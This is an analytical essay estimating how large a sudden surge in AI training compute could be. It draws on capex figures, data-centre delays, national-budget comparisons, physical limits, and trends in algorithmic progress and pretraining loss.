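Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for 2026 twice, but only the second cut was due to a delay. The first cut, in July, took the forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion because of an accounting change, according to CFO Dive. Microsoft began spreading the cost of its buildings over a longer period, so fewer of its future data-centre leases would count as capex.

In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast to about $170 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Some contracts for GPU capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*), so a lack of customers doesn't explain the cut.

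Other companies that rent out AI chips have missed their schedules too. IREN pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI cloud revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Its AI cloud business took in $200 million in the latest quarter, so it has to grow about fivefold to reach the target.

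The delayed $5 billion is only 3% of Microsoft's capex forecast, and the company expects capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027, partly because the late capacity will arrive then, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*.

A delay does much more harm to a lab that is trying to get ahead, because the trend keeps rising. At 5× a year, the largest training run grows 2.2× in six months. Suppose a lab orders a cluster twice as large as it needs to stay on trend, but the cluster arrives six months late. Its jump factor is then 2 / 2.2, or about 0.9, so the lab has fallen slightly behind the trend. Europe expects its first gigafactories about three and a half years after announcing them. If the trend lasted that long, the largest run would have grown about 280-fold.

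Some stages of delivery have become faster. Nvidia's biggest customers brought its newest chip platform, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, according to Epoch AI. But installation is the last stage, and saving two months there doesn't help much if the building or its power supply is six months late. xAI saved more time by starting with existing buildings and bringing its own generators, and Anthropic by renting a site that was already operating.

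### Chips that do other work

Even when chips arrive on time, most are never used for a final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the cost of training the models they released.

| Company | R&D compute spending over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
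|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each model took to train, divided by the chips' probable speed to get GPU-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They matched each company's spending to models released about three months later, since developers pay for compute before a model comes out.

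MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes research on video. All three shares are of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments.

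These shares can be used to estimate how much AI compute spending goes to final training runs. Research and training took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If the same was true of every leading lab, and final runs took 10% to 23% of that portion, final runs used 6% to 14% of the labs' compute. The five leading labs had about 38% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so their final runs used roughly 2% to 5% of the world total.

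If extra money follows the same pattern, only 2 to 5 cents of each extra dollar spent on AI compute pays for a final run at one of the five labs. Based on OpenAI's own 9.6%, less than one cent of that dollar goes to final runs at OpenAI. The pattern is an average from a few companies and years, and a lab that suddenly received more money could spend it differently.

Because the share is low, a lab can also make its largest run much bigger without buying more compute. If OpenAI raised the share for final runs from 9.6% to MiniMax's 22.6%, it could spend 2.4 times as much on them. Raising the share to 50% would allow 5.2 times as much. The gain for a single model could be even larger, because OpenAI's 9.6% covered several models. DeepMind did something similar with Google's chips in 2017.

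A lab can do this only until it runs out of other work to stop, and it gives up the experiments that show which methods work. Companies behind the frontier can copy those methods, so they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

The leading labs don't seem eager to put all their compute into one training run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, although the company had enough chips to train much larger models. That could change if bigger runs start to look more valuable. Patel expects the labs to shift compute from serving customers to training as AI gets closer to improving itself.

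### Investors who want to see results first

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that cautious investors and longer projects would soon slow the growth of AI compute. No one knows how much a far larger cluster would earn, so investors would rather increase spending about tenfold, see how much revenue the new models generate, and decide whether to continue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

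Lead time, measured from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, also grows with each step.

| Main task | Size of the investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
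| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although another passage in the same article implies eight months. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

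Waiting for one project to finish before starting the next slows spending growth a lot. In a simplified case where investors wait this way and increase spending tenfold at each step, spending grows 3.2× a year if the lead time is two years, but only 1.7× a year if it is four and a half years.

Spending did not slow in 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute bill, and the hyperscalers' capital spending roughly doubled. Investors also paid for new projects before the old ones had finished. Lenders promised $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips, mostly before its revenue rose sharply.

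Investors didn't have to wait for each cluster to be finished, because they could judge returns much sooner from revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The 2025 article had said that its argument would weaken if investors could judge returns before deployment. It also said that a determined builder could shorten lead times, as xAI had at Colossus 1. xAI did so again at Colossus 2.

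Epoch AI was right that investors prefer to invest in steps. Anthropic's lenders release their money in about 16 stages, and Nvidia agreed to back only the first phase of OpenAI's data centre in Ohio. But the steps now overlap, so they slow growth much less than Epoch AI expected.

Chip factories still take years to build, and the money arrived before new ones were ready. Part of the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted therefore seems to have shown up as higher prices. The article was mainly about a lab's total compute, and it predicted that training runs would keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years as labs gave them a larger share. That period is now ending, so the forecast of slower training growth is still mostly untested.

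### Does competition use up the jumps?

An older dispute about AI progress bears on whether anyone will ever find a large jump worth paying for. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI's effects on the world would probably grow gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects more sudden changes. The two debated the question in writing in 2021.

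Christiano points out that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before a very good one. If the very good version would be extremely profitable, the worse one should already make some money, so competitors will build it first. The same applies to training runs. If a run ten times larger than today's would clearly pay for itself, one three times larger probably would have paid earlier, and some lab would already have trained it. Because many rich competitors are looking for such opportunities, no one gets to make the whole jump at once.

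Yudkowsky replied that markets can miss large opportunities. Competition is good at correcting share prices, because anyone who spots a mistake can quickly profit from it. It is less good at picking out a research idea that few people believe in and outsiders can't easily check. The people who see the opportunity may lack money, and funders may not know whom to trust. One group can then get far ahead before others understand what it has done.

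The years before ChatGPT fit Yudkowsky's view fairly well. AlphaGo Zero's training run used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2017, so a company could already afford that scale, but no one trained a language model on it until GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3's run cost about $2 million, which dozens of companies could have paid. ChatGPT then changed investors' minds so abruptly that spending on Nvidia's AI chips more than quadrupled in a year. That would have been unlikely if investors had already understood what language models were worth.

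Christiano could answer that competition was weak because hardly anyone was making money from large models yet. Once companies started to, rivals responded quickly. More than 30 models had reached GPT-4's scale by mid-2025, and no known run since GPT-4 has been far above the trend. With AI investment near $1 trillion a year, it is much harder to believe that everyone has overlooked a profitable way to spend ten times as much.

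A lab could still surprise its rivals by changing how it uses the chips it has. If its researchers privately discovered that very large runs were worth far more than others thought, the lab could stop most other work and train a model several times larger than planned. It would not need to convince investors, and rivals might not find out until the run was over.

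## The largest plausible surge in years of ordinary progress

A lab can get ahead of the trend by redirecting chips from its other work, but only until there are none left to redirect. After that it needs more money, and past US spending gives a rough idea of the most a country could provide. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP at its peak, NASA took 0.8% during Apollo, and the armed forces took nearly 40% during the Second World War. If the five hyperscalers doubled their capex again by 2028, they would spend about 5% of GDP. Even a wartime budget would bring the largest training runs forward by about three years at most, and probably by much less.

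### Four budgets against today's spending

Wachter and Wachter project American GDP of about $31.5 trillion in 2026. At that GDP, the four budgets would be $126 billion, $252 billion, $1.6 trillion and $12.6 trillion a year. This money would buy chips and buildings, so for the industry as a whole it should be compared with AI capex, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If a government added the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, $126 billion, to what companies already spend, the total would rise by only about an eighth.

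A single lab needs a different calculation because labs mostly rent their compute. OpenAI's planned compute bill of $50 billion for 2026 covers one year's use of hardware that costs far more to buy, so a hardware purchase has to be converted into a yearly charge before the two are compared. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, a year's use of new hardware costs about 32% of its price. Apollo's share of GDP would buy $252 billion of hardware, which would provide about $81 billion worth of use in its first year. Adding that to OpenAI's $50 billion would multiply its spending by 2.6. Without the conversion, the same budget would appear to multiply OpenAI's compute by six.

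| Yearly budget, share of US GDP | Amount | Industry spending, relative to 2026 | OpenAI's spending, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, as for the Manhattan Project | $126 billion | 1.1× | 1.8× |
| 0.8%, as for NASA | $252 billion | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | 2.6× | 11× |
| 40%, as in the Second World War | $12.6 trillion | 13.6× | 82× |

Each row adds the budget to existing spending, and the last column assumes that OpenAI gets all of it.

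Counting chips gives a similar answer. At Colossus 2's cost of $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the smallest budget would buy 3.9 million of them and the largest 394 million. OpenAI would have about 6.8 million at the end of 2026 if its compute grew fourfold during the year. Adding the purchased chips would multiply its compute by 1.6 with the smallest budget and by 59 with the largest.

At a growth rate of 5× a year, the wartime budget equals 1.6 years of growth for the industry and 2.7 years for OpenAI, without accounting for prices or delays. The industry figure changes little if different companies are counted. The four largest expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. The wartime budget is about 17 times that, or 1.8 years of growth.

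### After delays and higher prices

These figures assume that the chips arrive at once and at today's prices. A more realistic calculation needs two further assumptions:

- **Delay.** The new chips start work a year after the decision to buy them. By then, the industry's capex has grown by half, to $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's bill has tripled to $150 billion.
- **Prices.** The elasticity of supply is 1, so doubling the industry's total spending buys only 1.41 times as many chips.

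For example, 5% of GDP buys hardware that provides about $500 billion worth of use a year. Added to OpenAI's usual $150 billion, this gives it 4.4 times the money it would have had on trend. But the industry's total spending also doubles, which raises prices by 43%, so OpenAI gets 3.0 times the compute.

| Yearly budget, share of US GDP | Industry's jump factor | Years at 5× a year | OpenAI's jump factor | Years at 5× a year |
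|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.04 | under 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.8% | 1.08 | under 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9 | 1.4 |

These figures in years apply to the largest training run if it keeps its usual share of the compute. With an elasticity of 3, the wartime budget would be equivalent to 1.0 year of ordinary progress for the industry and 1.7 years for OpenAI. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figures would be 0.5 years for the industry and 1.1 for OpenAI.

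The wartime result for the industry is probably too high. The computing power of chips sold already grows 2.5× a year, so a jump factor of 3.1 would mean producing nearly eight times as much as the year before. By comparison, American aircraft output grew by a factor of about 2.6 in 1941 and 2.7 in 1942. The assumed delay is also optimistic, since a gigawatt site typically takes 2.1 years to build and Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months.

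Comparing a planned run with an existing model makes it easy to overlook the effect of delay. Berg and Ho described their national project's run as about 500 times larger than Grok 3. A 500-fold increase is 3.9 years of growth at 5× a year, but nearly 2.9 years would pass between Grok 3 and the end of 2027, so the project would be only about one year ahead of that trend.

Changing how labs use their chips adds more compute to a training run than most of these budgets would. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have trained a model with five times the compute predicted by the trend if it had used all its chips for that one run. If the same fivefold gain were still possible after OpenAI received 5% of GDP, the combined jump factor would be about 15, or 1.7 years of ordinary progress. This is perhaps the largest surge a single company could plausibly manage, and it would have to shut down its products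 and other research during the run.

A hundredfold jump, equal to 2.9 years of ordinary progress, would require both a wartime budget and pooled chips. At the end of 2025, pooling the five leading labs' chips for one run would have given a jump factor of 19, and using every AI chip in the world would have given 50. Multiplying these by the industry's factor of 3.1 gives 58 and 154. Both the spending and the pooling would have to work almost perfectly, and the gain from pooling shrinks as the leading labs get a larger share of the world's chips.

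### Years of what?

Ten years of growth at 5× a year is a nearly ten-million-fold increase, which no budget can pay for. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output. Spending all of that output on AI would therefore raise capex from $1 trillion by only a little more than a hundredfold, or about three years of growth.

Price-performance improves by a factor of only 54 in ten years. Multiplying Grok 4's training cost by 54 gives $27 billion, about half of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. One company could therefore pay for a training run ten years ahead on this measure. The whole industry could not raise its spending 54-fold, because that would take about half of the world's output.

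In a race between frontier labs, where the right baseline is compute growth of 5× a year, a lab that triples its compute gains about eight months on its rivals. The rivals can catch up by continuing to scale as they had already planned.

For buyers with flat budgets, growth in price-performance is the better guide, and at that rate a tenfold compute gap takes 5.8 years to close if training methods do not improve.

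A chipmaker or power company would do better to use the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold, which is 2.5× a year. At that rate, the industry's corrected wartime surge equals 1.2 years of growth. It equals only 0.7 years of growth for the largest training run, because the computing power used in the largest run has been growing faster than chip output.

### Spending the headroom early

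Headroom is the ratio of the most an actor could spend to what it spends now. A surge uses up headroom that ordinary growth would have used later, so compute has to grow more slowly afterwards.

Suppose a lab can never spend more than ten times what it spends today. Normally its spending grows 3.5× a year until it reaches that limit, while price-performance grows 1.49× a year. The table compares the lab's compute on this path with its compute if it raises spending to the limit immediately. Today's compute is set to 1.

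| Time from now | Compute on the usual path | Compute after an immediate surge | Jump factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 5.2 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 22 months | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| 3 years | 33 | 33 | 1 |

The surge gives the lab a compute advantage that lasts 22 months. During those months, its compute grows 1.49× a year instead of 5.2×. The early lead could still be valuable if the lab used it to earn money or improve its methods, either of which would change its later compute growth. But an observer who extrapolated from the surge would greatly overestimate that growth.

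Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs can no longer take chips from other users, keeping their compute growing 4× a year would require AI capex to more than double annually, even as chips improve. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would take capex to $8 trillion in 2030 and $16 trillion in 2031. The 2031 figure would be about 44% of American GDP if the economy grows 3% a year, so AI spending would reach wartime levels within four years without any sudden surge.

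A slowdown at that point would not stop progress. Epoch AI points out that companies could keep adding chips for years even if capex stayed flat, since each year's purchases add to those still in use. Chips would also get better, and researchers could train new models with the same amount of compute.

The limit itself could rise if AI made the economy much larger. Tom Davidson, who now writes for the research organisation Forethought, built a model with this feature in 2023, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The model links spending to what AI can do:

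1. More compute and better training methods allow AI to do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
2. At first, investment in AI grows at a moderate rate. Once AI can automate enough tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its value and raise spending faster.
3. The extra money pays for more chips, more research and larger training runs, up to limits on the share of resources that AI can take.
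4. AI then automates more work, including some of the research on chips and software. That raises output and makes each dollar buy more effective compute.

A wake-up alone only makes spending reach its limit sooner. If AI capex grew 1.7× a year from $1 trillion, it would reach the wartime budget of $12.6 trillion in 4.8 years, or in 3.7 years if it doubled annually. Economic growth would raise the limit, but doubling GDP would only double the largest possible budget, adding about five months of progress at 5× a year. For the acceleration in Davidson's model to last, most of it has to come from automated research and production.

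After ChatGPT, spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose 4.6-fold in a year, which looks like a first wake-up. Investors are already funding AI on a scale that would have seemed implausible in 2022. Some of the acceleration Davidson modelled may therefore have already happened, leaving less for a future surge.

### How large could a run be in 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could physically keep growing 4× a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a 2019 model that produced only rudimentary text. It left mostly open whether companies would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

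Its estimates of four physical limits show what might stop a much larger run:

| Limit in 2030 | Assumption | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
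| Latency | Signal delays on current chip systems | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency would limit even a developer with unlimited money. Each training step can start only after the previous one finishes, and data takes time to move through the model and between chips. More chips can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra data hardly improves the model. A larger model then needs more sequential steps, and extra chips can't shorten them.

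Measured from Grok 4, training compute would reach the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch AI projects in early 2029 if it grew 5× a year, or in late 2029 if it grew 4× a year. Limits on chips and latency would soon constrain a developer who wanted to go far beyond that run. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips allows 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, equivalent to 0.9 more years of growth at 5× a year. Its lower estimate for latency allows 15 times the projected run, or 1.7 more years. A hundredfold jump would exceed both limits, so it would require better hardware or training methods as well as money.

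Epoch AI's power estimate now looks low. It expected about 30 gigawatts of American AI data centres by 2030 and thought one company might use 8 gigawatts of that for a single training run. OpenAI alone now expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Power could still limit a sudden surge, because a developer willing to pay for new power stations would have to plan three to five years ahead, by Epoch AI's estimate.

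Epoch AI took growth in training compute as given and looked for physical obstacles, while Davidson's model derives spending from AI's economic value. His model can therefore produce a surge that extrapolating from the past would not show. But its result depends on when the wake-up happens and how strongly investors respond, and there is little evidence for setting either number in advance.

### From compute to capability

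A tenfold increase in compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable, and progress also comes from better training methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast these methods improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months, which is a 2.8× efficiency gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3×, and Dario Amodei guessed about 4×.

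With physical compute growing 5× a year, effective compute then grows 14× to 20× a year. A spending surge multiplies effective and physical compute by the same factor, but because effective compute ordinarily grows faster, the surge equals fewer years of ordinary progress.

| Jump factor | At 5× a year, physical compute | At 15× a year | At 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (OpenAI with 5% of GDP) | 0.7 years | 0.4 | 0.4 |
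| 9 (OpenAI with 40% of GDP) | 1.4 years | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 17 (wartime budget over four firms' capex) | 1.8 years | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Better methods help buyers with flat budgets even more. If methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.49×, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. Buyers who can afford only a tenth of a run's cost could then match its performance after 1.5 years, compared with 5.8 years if only chip prices improved.

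Capability scores offer another way to measure a surge. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its leading score has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute produced that rise, a tenfold surge would add about 12 points, or ten months of progress.

That estimate probably overstates the effect of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger runs have traditionally used most of their compute at this stage. Before reasoning models, the index rose only 6 points a year. Epoch AI links the later acceleration to changes that arrived within a few months of each other: more compute for running models, more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and models that write out their reasoning. If 15-fold growth in effective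 pretraining compute accounted for only the earlier 6 points, a tenfold surge would add 5 points, or about four months of progress at today's pace.

The acceleration doesn't appear in Epoch AI's index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. That index rose at a steady rate throughout. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The result fits the idea that newer training methods, more than larger pretraining runs, drove the faster gains elsewhere. A developer could also spend money from a surge on those methods, in which case the surge would be worth more than four months of ordinary progress.

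### The faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published more direct evidence on pretraining in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should track their models' loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

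METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for a change in the trend by fitting two connected lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

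The faster ordinary progress is, the less time a surge saves. A surge that lowers a model's loss by 0.05 would save 2.3 years at the old rate of progress but less than four months at the new rate. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Without any surge, OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old rate.

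However, the slow period may be the unusual one. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems in early 2026, and then applied two years of research at once. It also had plenty of chips available for larger runs. The scores fit this account, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

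A rough calculation also suggests that OpenAI has been catching up. It assumes that each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by the same amount. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute has grown 15× a year since February 2026, it grew only about 1.5× a year before that. Earlier growth of 15× a year would imply growth of more than a hundred-million-fold a year since, which is impossible. Unless something is wrong with the data, OpenAI must have been well below the usual trend in the earlier period.

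Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect the comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the break.

Anthropic's figures also suggest a real acceleration, but a smaller one. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. The two companies test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable.

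A longer average is therefore safer than either of METR's two rates. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76 in 2026, or about 0.04 to 0.05 a year. At that rate, the example surge would equal a little over a year of ordinary progress. If the new rate lasts through 2027, catching up will no longer explain it well, and the shorter estimate of four months will be more plausible.

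Loss doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. According to Techkoll, Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a lot while hardly changing loss. That may be why neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays nearly flat.

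There is separate evidence that capabilities are improving faster at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress on its own version of the capabilities index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR had no decisive evidence but thought AI had probably caused much of the gain. If the whole frontier sped up that much, a surge that added a fixed number of points would equal about half as many years of ordinary progress as before.

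### What if more compute speeds up research?

These conversions assume that a surge makes training runs larger but leaves the pace of research unchanged, so they could greatly understate the surge's value. A lab with ten times as much compute could also run more experiments and more AI systems that help with research, so its training methods might improve faster too.

Suppose methods normally improve 3× a year, and a lab keeps ten times its usual compute for a whole year. How much it gains depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute:

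| Effect of ten times the compute on research speed | Extra gain from better methods after a year | Total jump in effective compute | Years at 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 10 | 0.9 |
| Twice as fast | 3× | 30 | 1.3 |
| 3.2 times as fast | 11× | 107 | 1.7 |

In the last row, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and the surge is worth twice as much as in the first row. The gain would continue in later years if the lab kept its advantage in compute.

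The main disagreement is about what limits research. A surge in compute should help a lot if experiments are the bottleneck, but less if good ideas and skilled work are scarcer, unless the compute is used to run more AI systems that do research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck. This rules out the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more chips. Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit a bit later. A surge in compute would then help more than it would today, because it would relieve the shortage.

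Some methods also improve efficiency more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A technique that uses only part of a model for each piece of text might improve efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in one of 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that jumped ahead in compute would get such gains earlier than its rivals. But the usual 3× yearly improvement may already include some of these gains, so adding them to that rate would overstate the surge's value.

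If the lab stopped all experiments for 100 days to train one enormous model, it would give up as much as a 1.35-fold improvement in methods, at the usual rate of 3× a year. That loss is small compared with the gain from a fivefold larger run, but the lab would get none of the extra research speed in the table. To speed up research, it would have to leave much of the new compute to its researchers and accept a smaller jump in its largest run.
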